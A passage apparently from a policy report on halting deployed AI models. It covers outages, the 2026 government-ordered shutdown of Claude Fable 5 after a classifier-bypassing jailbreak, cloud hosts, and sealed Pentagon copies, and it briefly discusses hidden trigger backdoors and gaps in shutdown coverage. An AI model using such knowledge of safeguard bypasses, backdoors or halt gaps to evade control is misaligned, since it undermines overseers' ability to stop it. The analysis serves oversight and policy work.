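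The second model must also have enough machines for the extra traffic. On 14 July 2026 a routing change concentrated ChatGPT's web traffic on a small part of the available capacity and overloaded it. OpenAI (2026) reported that affected users could not load the site or sign in for about 40 minutes. Moving all of a popular model's customers to another model at once could cause a similar failure, which is a good reason to move them gradually if the danger allows the delay.

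### Outages as accidental tests

Large outages suggest how much of a service one failure can stop. On 23 November 2026, a single fault caused errors in at least five Claude models, on both the website and the API. Anthropic deployed a fix 18 minutes after its first notice, but the service did not look normal for another hour, according to the tracking site IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). The models evidently shared some infrastructure, so a deliberate change there could stop them all together, although it would be a poor way to halt only one.

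The competing services ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that the three seldom go down together. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT for 34 minutes, while parts of Grok were unavailable for about three and a half hours. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre that also affected other companies using the site. Nobody has confirmed that the three failures had a common cause.

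None of these outages was clearly total. The companies mostly reported "elevated errors" or trouble for "some users", so other requests were still getting answers. The December 2024 failure came closest, since every OpenAI product was badly degraded or unavailable at some point. The outages are weak evidence that a deliberate halt would be incomplete, because engineers were trying to keep the services running rather than shut them down. They are better evidence that a failure in a few shared systems can stop most of a service.

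Outsiders can see a public outage almost immediately, and their measurements are a better way to time a halt than the developer's announcements, which can come late. The monitoring company ThousandEyes detected errors from the Claude API around the world at about 14:20 UTC on 23 June 2026 (*Claude Outage Analysis*, 2026). Anthropic had posted its first notice at 14:19 (The Next Web, *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week*, 2026). But five days earlier, a 45-minute disruption had been over for a minute when Anthropic posted that it had identified the cause (*Service disruption on Claude services*, 2026).

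Even the developer may not know at first which parts of a service have stopped. On 2 March 2026 Anthropic announced that the Claude API was working and that the problem was in the website and the sign-in system. Seventy-six minutes later it reported that some API functions were failing too, according to *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026). In a halt, it would be dangerous to think every route to the model was closed when one was still open. After switching off the model, engineers can check for open routes by sending test requests through the website, the API and the batch queue.

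## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to both models to comply with a US government order. The timing is unusually clear because one customer was sending Fable 5 about one request a minute when it stopped responding, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

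### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use its models to defend software against attack. Anthropic considers the underlying model better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker break into a system. Whether Fable 5 was safe to release therefore depended on its safeguards.

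The most important of these were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would reach only tasks that were probably harmless. It also kept customers' prompts and Fable 5's answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. When it released the model, it warned that probably nobody can make an AI model that resists every jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

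Fable 5 was soon available from several suppliers besides Anthropic, so a complete shutdown had to stop it everywhere it was offered. GitHub (2026) began adding it to ten versions of its programming assistant, Copilot, including a mobile app and extensions for several code editors. Amazon offered it in two of its regions through Bedrock, its service for renting access to models, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

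### From Amazon's discovery to the government's letter

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also supplies its models. Its researchers were stress-testing Fable 5 when they found prompts that got past the safeguards and produced information useful for a cyberattack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

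Somebody found the problem and told the government about two days after the release, and the government issued an order about a day later. The US aviation regulator took 85 hours after the second crash to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.

Accounts of that Friday differ, especially on when a 90-minute deadline began. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. That deadline would have passed at 2:30 pm. Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the official letter. Tech Brew, however, counts the 90 minutes from the letter's arrival at 5:21 pm, which would have given Anthropic until 6:51 pm. The earlier deadline seems more likely, because Axios and Fortune both report that the export controls came after the ultimatum failed. Fable 5 was still answering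 about seven and a half hours after the earlier deadline and about three hours after the later one.

One official told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early on Friday but could not persuade it to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports both Sacks's account and Amodei's argument that the bypass was narrow. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

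The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* reported that it required a licence to export either model or transfer it within the United States. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter had arrived at 5:21 pm and that it would disable both models for all customers. The company later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

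The government apparently wanted this result. Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the order would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*.

### When Fable 5 stopped answering

Two public notices give an approximate time for the shutdown. Anthropic posted the first on its status page at 00:50 UTC on 13 June (8:50 pm Eastern on 12 June), 3 hours and 29 minutes after the letter. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of that notice, lists both the Claude website and the API as affected. Amazon posted the second at 01:26 UTC, 4 hours and 5 minutes after the letter. According to Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), Amazon told Bedrock customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users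 in all regions.

The time on a notice shows when a company announced a shutdown, and the model may have stopped earlier or later. Anthropic posted its notice before Fable 5 stopped. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, could still use the model through the website and Claude Code at 9:01 pm Eastern, 11 minutes after the notice went up. He then ran a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 through the API about once a minute. The 36th attempt got a reply just before 9:58 pm, and the 37th got an error at 9:59 pm.

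| Eastern time, 12 June | Time after the letter | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | 0 | The Commerce Department's letter reaches Anthropic |
| 8:50 pm | 3 h 29 min | Anthropic posts its status notice |
| 9:01 pm | 3 h 40 min | Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| 9:26 pm | 4 h 5 min | Amazon posts its Bedrock notice |
| 9:57 pm | 4 h 36 min | Willison's script gets its last answer |
| 9:59 pm | 4 h 38 min | The API refuses the script's next request |

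Willison's log shows that his account lost API access to Fable 5 69 minutes after Anthropic announced the cut-off, with the time known to within about a minute. This agrees with reports by Axios and Fortune that the model was offline by about 10 pm. However, the log covers only Fable 5 and one customer's account. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later if Anthropic made the change in stages, and the log does not show when access to Mythos 5 or access through Bedrock ended.

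The error also suggests how Anthropic stopped the model. It was a "not found" error with a message that recommended another model, Opus 4.8, and linked to the company's statement, so Anthropic had evidently prepared the message. The error came back within about a second, whereas the last two successful answers had taken four or five seconds. Anthropic's systems therefore probably rejected the request before it reached a machine running the model, which is consistent with removing Fable 5 from the router's list of models.

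The 4 hours and 38 minutes include more than the technical work. Anthropic had to read the order, decide that it could not comply by excluding only foreigners, write to its customers and contact Amazon. Amodei's call to Lutnick also came after the letter. The company had decided by 8:50 pm, when it posted the notice, so the remaining 69 minutes are closer to the time it took to carry out the shutdown. Even that is probably longer than the technical minimum, since OpenAI's routing fault of June 2025 began and ended within 13 minutes. Anthropic did not explain the delay in either of its two statements. Its engineers may have made the change in stages or waited for suppliers such as Amazon.

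US airlines grounded the 737 MAX slightly faster than Anthropic shut down its models. Their last passenger flight landed about four hours after the grounding order, even though the few dozen aircraft in the air had to reach an airport first. Worldwide, the shutdown was days faster than the grounding, because Anthropic's decision applied everywhere that evening.

### Who lost access and what kept running

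The halt scores very high on reach if reach means customers. GitHub suspended Fable 5 in every version of Copilot on 12 June. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* reports that the company also suspended the model for all users of its AI Gateway, which passes customers' requests to many models. The software company Notion, which offers Fable 5 inside its note-taking product, posted a notice that it had disabled the model at 3:04 am on 13 June, according to Pulsetic's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026). If that time is in UTC, the notice appeared more than an hour after Willison's script failed.

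Notion's notice came later, but its customers may not have kept the model any longer. A business that passes requests to Anthropic has no copy of the weights, so its customers lose the model when Anthropic refuses the requests, even if the business's menus still list it. Amazon's part was more important because Bedrock's customers do not go through Anthropic's API, so Amazon had to cut them off separately.

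How many copies of the models the shutdown reached is harder to judge, because no public notice gives the number Anthropic kept for its own staff, and customers could not have seen those copies. But the order covered the company's foreign employees, so on paper it applied beyond the public service.

The halt left other models available. Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 remained on Copilot, and Amazon told customers they could keep using every other model. By comparison, one accidental fault disrupted at least five Claude models at once. Anthropic could evidently remove one model without disturbing the infrastructure it shares with the others.

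The shutdown cut off all users, Americans as well as the foreign nationals whom the order concerned. But Anthropic could cut off a single customer when it knew the customer's name. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that, several weeks before the shutdown, the US government had asked Anthropic to end a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic quickly did so. Removing one customer from a list of vetted organisations is much easier than sorting the public by nationality. If Anthropic had checked every customer's nationality beforehand, it could have followed the letter more exactly, although Lutnick's reply to Amodei suggests that this would not have satisfied the government.

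The halt also covered all uses, including translating documents and analysing spreadsheets, although the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found gave help with one kind of cybersecurity task. Anthropic later blocked the reported technique without withdrawing the model, but training the new safeguard and satisfying the government took more than two weeks. Until then, only a complete halt could ensure that nobody used the bypass on Fable 5.

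The shutdown was easier because the model was so new. Anthropic said it had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but few businesses can have come to depend on it in three days. Notion switched its customers' automated agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which many of them had presumably used the week before. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year would be harder.

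### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much danger Amazon's discovery revealed. On 12 June Anthropic wrote that it had seen the technique identify a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. It described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company classed this as routine defensive work that its classifiers had blocked only as a precaution.

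Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 40 cybersecurity experts signed a letter against the ban, Tech Brew reported. According to Axios, the experts wrote that other leading models had the same weakness.

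Officials thought the danger was more serious. Sources told Axios that the bypass gave access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An administration official said that no other model on the market matched Mythos and that the government needed time to strengthen its own defences. The news site Semafor reported, as Nolan recounts, that the government suspected a China-linked group of already using the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence there was. Anthropic told the site that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

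Officials complained partly about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access or moving to fix the problem. That may explain why the government acted so quickly, but it is not evidence that the bypass was dangerous.

Anthropic has the better case on the contents of Amazon's report. It named the models that could do the same things, and an outside expert who had read the report supported Anthropic. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but described no results that would show a greater danger.

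The government still had a reasonable worry. Amazon's report showed what its researchers had obtained from Fable 5, but others might obtain more. Behind its safeguards, Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, so if a fairly simple request could unlock one blocked task, officials might well ask what else it could unlock. Anthropic answered that it had designed the classifiers so that someone who got past them in a minor way would reach only borderline tasks that were probably harmless. The company also says nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Checking this properly would mean trying the technique on many harmful tasks, which is difficult to do in an afternoon.

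The US government treated Fable 5 much as EASA had treated the 737 MAX, and acted before anyone had established how serious the danger was.

Anthropic has since proposed a way of scoring jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score would depend on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It could score higher on effort, because Anthropic had argued that the jailbreak was relatively simple. A common scale would not have settled the dispute, but it would have let the two sides argue about something more specific than whether Anthropic was being serious.

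### Other models could write the same exploit

Anthropic also tested whether less capable models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Many of them could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic then tried the task that looked most like an attack, writing the code that demonstrated how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. All eight models it names succeeded:

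- five Claude models, namely Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7.

Halting Fable 5 therefore did not remove this ability from public use. Its users could get the same demonstration from the model Anthropic recommended in its error message, or from a competitor. Even if the government had ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to withdraw all seven of their models, anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could have kept running it.

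Grounding works better in this respect because the danger usually comes from something particular to one type of aircraft. In 2019, investigators suspected software on the 737 MAX, so an airline that moved its passengers to an Airbus avoided the fault. But Notion's customers moved to Opus 4.8, which could write the same exploit. A regulator that wants to stop a dangerous ability has to find out which other models have it before ordering a halt, or users may just move to one of those models.

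However, the test covered only one exploit, and a fairly easy one if a model as small as Haiku 4.5 could write it. Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at the harder work of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If so, the halt deprived Mythos 5's partners of a capability they could not get elsewhere. It may also have protected the public from what a more serious jailbreak of Fable 5 would have released, but nobody had demonstrated such a jailbreak.

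### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Some officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current methods.

The two sides made more progress on the narrower problem of blocking the technique Amazon had found. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already dealt with this. But the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's body for testing AI, judged the first changes inadequate and asked for more.

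Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to the company, the Center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, so sending it blocked requests makes sense only if Anthropic was right that the exploit was not especially dangerous.

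Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards, because its users were a short list of known organisations. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore it to a set of US organisations, which Lutnick's letter called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), but not yet to international partners.

The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had planned to restore its own services first, and the versions on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as soon as possible afterwards. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, got an answer from Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock at 06:50 UTC on 1 July, 18 days and about five hours after Willison's script failed.

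Some routes on Bedrock were still not working. Classmethod found the model listed as active in five regions, up from two before the halt, and got its answer through a route serving the United States. Requests through a global route failed, and another Amazon interface returned a model-not-found error in all five regions. Notion marked its incident as resolved later that day.

The halt lasted as long as the government required, and nothing in the public record shows a customer using Fable 5 between the cut-off and the end of June. It depended on Anthropic obeying an order backed by criminal and civil penalties, because the company still had the weights and could have made the model available again at any time. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told Vercel's customers that the restored Fable 5 was the same model as before, with only the safety classifiers changed.

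Fable 5 came back much faster than the 737 MAX, which took 20 months, because Anthropic could put its new classifier in front of the model without changing the model or asking customers to install anything. But this left the government with only the classifier to inspect, rather than a repaired model, and the classifier's main improvement was blocking a technique that everyone involved already knew about.

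## Copies run by cloud companies and customers

A developer's power to switch off a copy of a model depends on who operates the machine it runs on, and two customers of the same model may be using copies with different operators. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had to ask Amazon to cut off everyone who used the model through Bedrock, because Amazon operates the Bedrock servers. The Pentagon also runs Claude on classified networks that Anthropic cannot enter.

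### Who can stop each copy

The arrangements below are ordered from most to least developer control. A sealed deployment is a copy running in a network the developer cannot enter.

| How customers reach the model | Who operates the servers | What the developer can do alone | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or API | The developer, often on rented machines | Refuse every request | The company that rents out the machines |
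| A gateway, such as Vercel's | The developer or another host | Refuse requests that reach its own servers | The gateway, for its own customers |
| A cloud company's shop window, such as Claude Platform on AWS | The developer | Refuse every request | Probably the cloud company |
| A cloud company's own service, such as Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company | Ask the cloud company to stop | The cloud company |
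| A sealed deployment, such as Claude on classified Pentagon networks | The customer or its contractor | Nothing, once the model is running | The customer |

Anthropic owns the Claude weights in every row, so it can sue a host that misuses them, but a lawsuit does not itself shut down the host's servers.

Gateways such as Vercel's only forward requests and do not run their own copies of the model. Vercel told its customers in June that it did not know if or when Fable 5 would return, because it did not control the decision.

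A gateway with accounts at more than one host can undermine a halt. It might try Anthropic's servers first and, if it gets an error, send the same request to Bedrock. If Anthropic had refused requests in June without also asking Amazon to act, customers of such a gateway could have kept using Fable 5 without noticing any change.

### Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Claude in two ways. In one, Bedrock, Amazon operates everything between the customer and the model's weights. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that Amazon keeps a dedicated deployment account for each company whose models it offers. The account is a walled-off set of machines, storage and permissions inside Amazon's cloud. The model runs there, and the company that developed it has no access. A customer sends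 a request to a Bedrock address, and both the request and the model's response stay within Amazon's network.

Bedrock therefore has all the switches a developer has on its own service, but Amazon's engineers operate them. Anthropic cannot take a model off Bedrock's list, set a customer's usage limit to zero or unload the weights.

Anthropic also sees less of what customers do on Bedrock. Amazon generally does not share their prompts or the model's answers with the developer. Amazon looks for abuse with an automated system, and no person reads the text. A developer might notice a new kind of misuse on its own service without knowing that the same thing was happening on Bedrock. Detecting misuse often takes longer than switching off the model, so this limited visibility may be a bigger handicap than having to ask Amazon to act.

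Claude Platform on AWS went on sale in May 2026. Customers can sign in with their Amazon credentials and pay through their Amazon bill, but Anthropic operates the servers. According to AWS's documentation, Anthropic manages usage limits on this version, while AWS manages them on Bedrock. Anthropic can therefore halt Claude Platform on AWS as easily as its own API. Amazon could probably halt it too, because customers send their requests to an Amazon web address.

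The version Anthropic runs and the version on Amazon's Bedrock have the same basic price, according to AWS's *Build AI agents that scale*. Anthropic's version gets new features on the day they are released, while Bedrock customers wait for Amazon to integrate them. Amazon recommends Bedrock to organisations that need Amazon alone to handle their data, or that need its security certifications, including those for health records and US government work. Hospitals, banks and public agencies therefore have good reasons to choose Bedrock's version, which Anthropic cannot stop on its own.

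The cloud company that bills a customer may not operate the servers that run the model. In late 2025, Google ran Claude on its own cloud as a managed service, much as Amazon does with Bedrock. The version Microsoft had just begun selling through Foundry ran on Anthropic's servers, while Microsoft handled access and billing. Companies can change these arrangements or add new ones, as Amazon did in May, so a developer preparing for an emergency needs an up-to-date list of its hosts.

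### When the host is slow or unwilling

Amazon had good reasons to cooperate in June. The government had issued an order, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and wants to sell the next Claude model. Other requests might go less smoothly. The host's staff have to confirm that the request is genuine, find someone with the authority to act and make the change in every region where the model runs. Some customers may also have paid for guaranteed capacity, which Bedrock offers, and will object if they lose it.

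A halt is complete only when the slowest host has stopped its copies. Suppose 100 copies of a model are running: 70 on the developer's servers, 20 with one cloud company, 8 with another and 2 in sealed deployments. The developer stops its own copies in one hour. The first cloud company takes two hours, and the second takes nine because the request arrives in the middle of the night. The halt has reached 70% of the copies after one hour, 90% after two and 98% after nine, and it goes no further unless the holders of the sealed copies decide to stop them. The developer could truthfully announce after one hour that it had switched off the model, but anyone with an account at the second cloud company could use it for eight more hours.

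If a host refused outright to switch off its copy of a model, the developer could sue for breach of contract or withhold its next model, but neither would stop the copy already running. Refusal is unlikely, because a cloud company that ignored the request would have trouble getting another model from any developer.

A host with its own licence is in a stronger position because it might have the right to refuse to withdraw a model. Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032. Microsoft builds those models into its own software and sells access to them through its cloud. If OpenAI decided that one of them was too dangerous to run, Microsoft would probably agree. If it disagreed, the outcome would depend on the detailed terms of the contract, which lawyers would need time to argue about. A developer that wants the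 power to withdraw a model from a partner should secure it in a written contract before handing over the weights.

### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The military keeps these networks separate from the public internet, so it cannot send requests from them to Anthropic's ordinary servers. The weights therefore have to go to the customer. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also had access, through other companies' platforms, to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work.

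A lawsuit made the technical details public. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and in early 2026 the company refused to drop these restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier that might sabotage its systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, where it had to explain what it could do to a model the military was using.

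According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" once a model is running inside a secure government network. Its staff cannot log in to change or disable the model, or see how the military is using it. The Pentagon can let in Anthropic engineers with security clearances, but it supervises them and decides what they work on.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts as undisputed and adds that Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it delivers the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Claude Gov includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. The two restrictions were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or finding out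 whether the military was keeping to them.

Anthropic cannot repair a sealed copy remotely either. It updates a Claude model by training a new one to replace it. Before the military can use the new model, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model each test it by comparing its answers to realistic prompts with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic answers questions about the results but does not run or supervise the tests. If it discovered a dangerous fault in a model the Pentagon was using, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement. The faulty model would keep running until the Pentagon approved the replacement or decided to work without a model.

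A sealed copy is therefore much like an aircraft that Boeing has sold, except that nobody outside the government can tell whether the copy is still in use.

Anthropic's claim to the courts that it had no switch is unusually credible, at least for the arrangements in place in 2026. The government could inspect the systems in question and would have gained a great deal by finding that Anthropic had a way in. It offered no evidence of one, and its lawyers eventually stopped arguing that one existed. Anthropic did have an obvious interest in making the claim, and most of the evidence for it came from a declaration by the company's own head of public sector business.

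### The Pentagon's fear of a shutdown in wartime

The Pentagon at first took the opposite view. On 2 March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a memo to justify the designation. He warned that the company might try to disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. The Pentagon repeated the warning in court two weeks later. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes its argument that Anthropic might do this if it felt that its "corporate 'red lines' are being crossed".

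Michael pointed to two events as signs that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. One was a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a restriction. The other was an Anthropic executive's remark to a military software supplier, questioning Claude's use in a particular operation. Anthropic took no action to stop that use, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Anthropic also offered to state in the contract that it had no veto over operations.

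The fear was reasonable for anyone who thought of Claude as an ordinary served model. Three months later Anthropic cut off every customer of Fable 5 in one evening, and no general would want that to happen during a battle. A developer's safeguards can also interfere with official work without a shutdown. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the Pentagon had its own copies of Claude, which had already solved the problem Michael described.

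In a declaration of 17 March he wrote that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers later told the court that the Pentagon's "true concern" was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version before delivering it, rather than Anthropic's access to running models.

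This second fear is harder to dismiss, because a developer could in principle train a model to fail when it encounters a certain phrase or subject. That would amount to a switch set before delivery, and the Pentagon's tests might miss it because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that many suppliers of military software could try to slip in unwanted functions undetected. However, this risk comes with every supplier of AI models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's. Its only basis for treating Anthropic differently was distrust of the company. Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of arguing about them in public.

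A hidden trigger would also make a poor emergency switch, because the developer would have to get the trigger phrase into a network it cannot access and could not tell whether the phrase had worked.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic fought the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the results conflict.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no basis for suspecting sabotage. The absence of a switch helped Anthropic, because Michael's memorandum had described a company that could interfere with a running model, and the government never explained in its record how Anthropic could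 do so.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Axios' *Anthropic* reported that the early rulings left Anthropic unable to take on new Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

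On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation, with one of the three judges dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Secretary of War had stayed within the law, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job. That reasoning does not depend on Anthropic having had a kill switch, because a court can defer to an official's judgement about whom to trust without deciding what the supplier's engineers can do. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The case was still open in mid-November.

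The dispute gives military customers a strong reason to insist on sealed copies from every supplier, because they will not want a model that its developer can turn off, whatever the contract says. If other governments draw the same conclusion, the share of copies that developers cannot reach will grow.

### Other sealed and on-site copies

Other developers, like Anthropic, have models that run outside their control. Newsday reported that OpenAI agreed to supply the US military after the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract. OpenAI had already announced in January 2025 that it would install a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In the same year, Google began offering its Gemini models on equipment that customers can keep in their own data centres, including ones with no internet connection.

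Customers have more control over some of these copies than others. If the equipment regularly connects to the developer's systems, the developer can make the model stop working when it stops receiving permission, as some office software does when a subscription lapses. This doesn't work on a machine with no outside connection, but the developer could still build in an expiry date, after which the customer would need a new key. In an emergency, the developer would have to wait for that date. A shorter expiry period would reduce the wait, but it would also give the developer the kind of power over its customer that alarmed the Pentagon.

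Encryption can let a customer run a model without being able to copy its weights. This protects the developer's property and limits the number of copies, which makes a later recall easier. But an encrypted model on an isolated machine keeps working for as long as the machine has the key.

Sealed copies are probably few compared with the copies that serve the public, and the organisations that hold them are large and identifiable. A government could find them much more easily than Merck could find Vioxx tablets in millions of homes. However, the government may itself be one of the customers holding a sealed copy, which would complicate the task.

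### Can a host stop what the developer will not?

Supporters of the claim about served models can reply that hosts make a halt easier, because each host adds a place where one can be imposed. If a developer refuses to withdraw a dangerous model, or its managers cannot agree, a government can go directly to the cloud company, which can turn off its own machines without the developer's permission.

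Federal agencies have shown that this works on a small scale. When President Trump ordered them to stop using Claude on 27 February 2026, eight civilian agencies issued final orders to end their use of it, most within hours. The General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, a platform that serves other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access for its staff, and officials at the Department of Homeland Security gave instructions to block Anthropic's tools at the network firewall. None of them needed Anthropic's help, but each agency could stop only its own people, and people elsewhere kept using Claude.

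Cloud companies have the same limitation on a larger scale. A second halt point is a backup only if it can stop the same copy as the first. If Anthropic had defied the government in June, Amazon could have removed Fable 5 from Bedrock, but Anthropic's own API would have kept serving it.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the developer would act in time in 90% of emergencies and the cloud company in 80%, and that one company's failure makes the other's no more likely. If either can stop a copy alone, as with Claude Platform on AWS, the copy keeps running only when both fail:

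0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2% of emergencies

If each company controls a different copy, as with Anthropic's API and Bedrock, both have to act to stop the model everywhere:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 72% of emergencies

The first arrangement is safer than relying on the developer alone, but the second is less safe, and every additional host with its own copy lowers the figure further. A government can improve the odds by sending its order to all the hosts at once, but it has to know who they are, and each still has to carry out the order.

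Developers rent many of their machines from cloud companies, which could stop a developer's own service by disconnecting those machines. Amazon or Google could do this to Anthropic, for example. The measure would be very crude, because the cloud company may not know which machines are running which model and would probably have to take down all the Claude models there to be sure of stopping one. Anthropic could also move the work to machines rented from another supplier, unless the government had ordered every supplier to act. The threat of disconnection might still be effective against a developer that refuses to cooperate.

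A host may not act without an order. Amazon knew about the bypass in Fable 5's safeguards before almost anyone else and could have stopped its own copies at any time, but it apparently kept selling the model until Anthropic asked it to stop. Amazon had good reasons to wait, since it was an investor and a supplier with customers of its own, and it may have thought that Anthropic or the government should decide.

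The Pentagon acted with even less urgency. On 5 March 2026, three days after Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove the company's products. Only the Pentagon could switch off its sealed copies, and it chose to leave them on. It was not responding to a dangerous fault in the model, and 180 days is a sensible period for replacing software that people rely on in wartime.

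## Copies inside the developer

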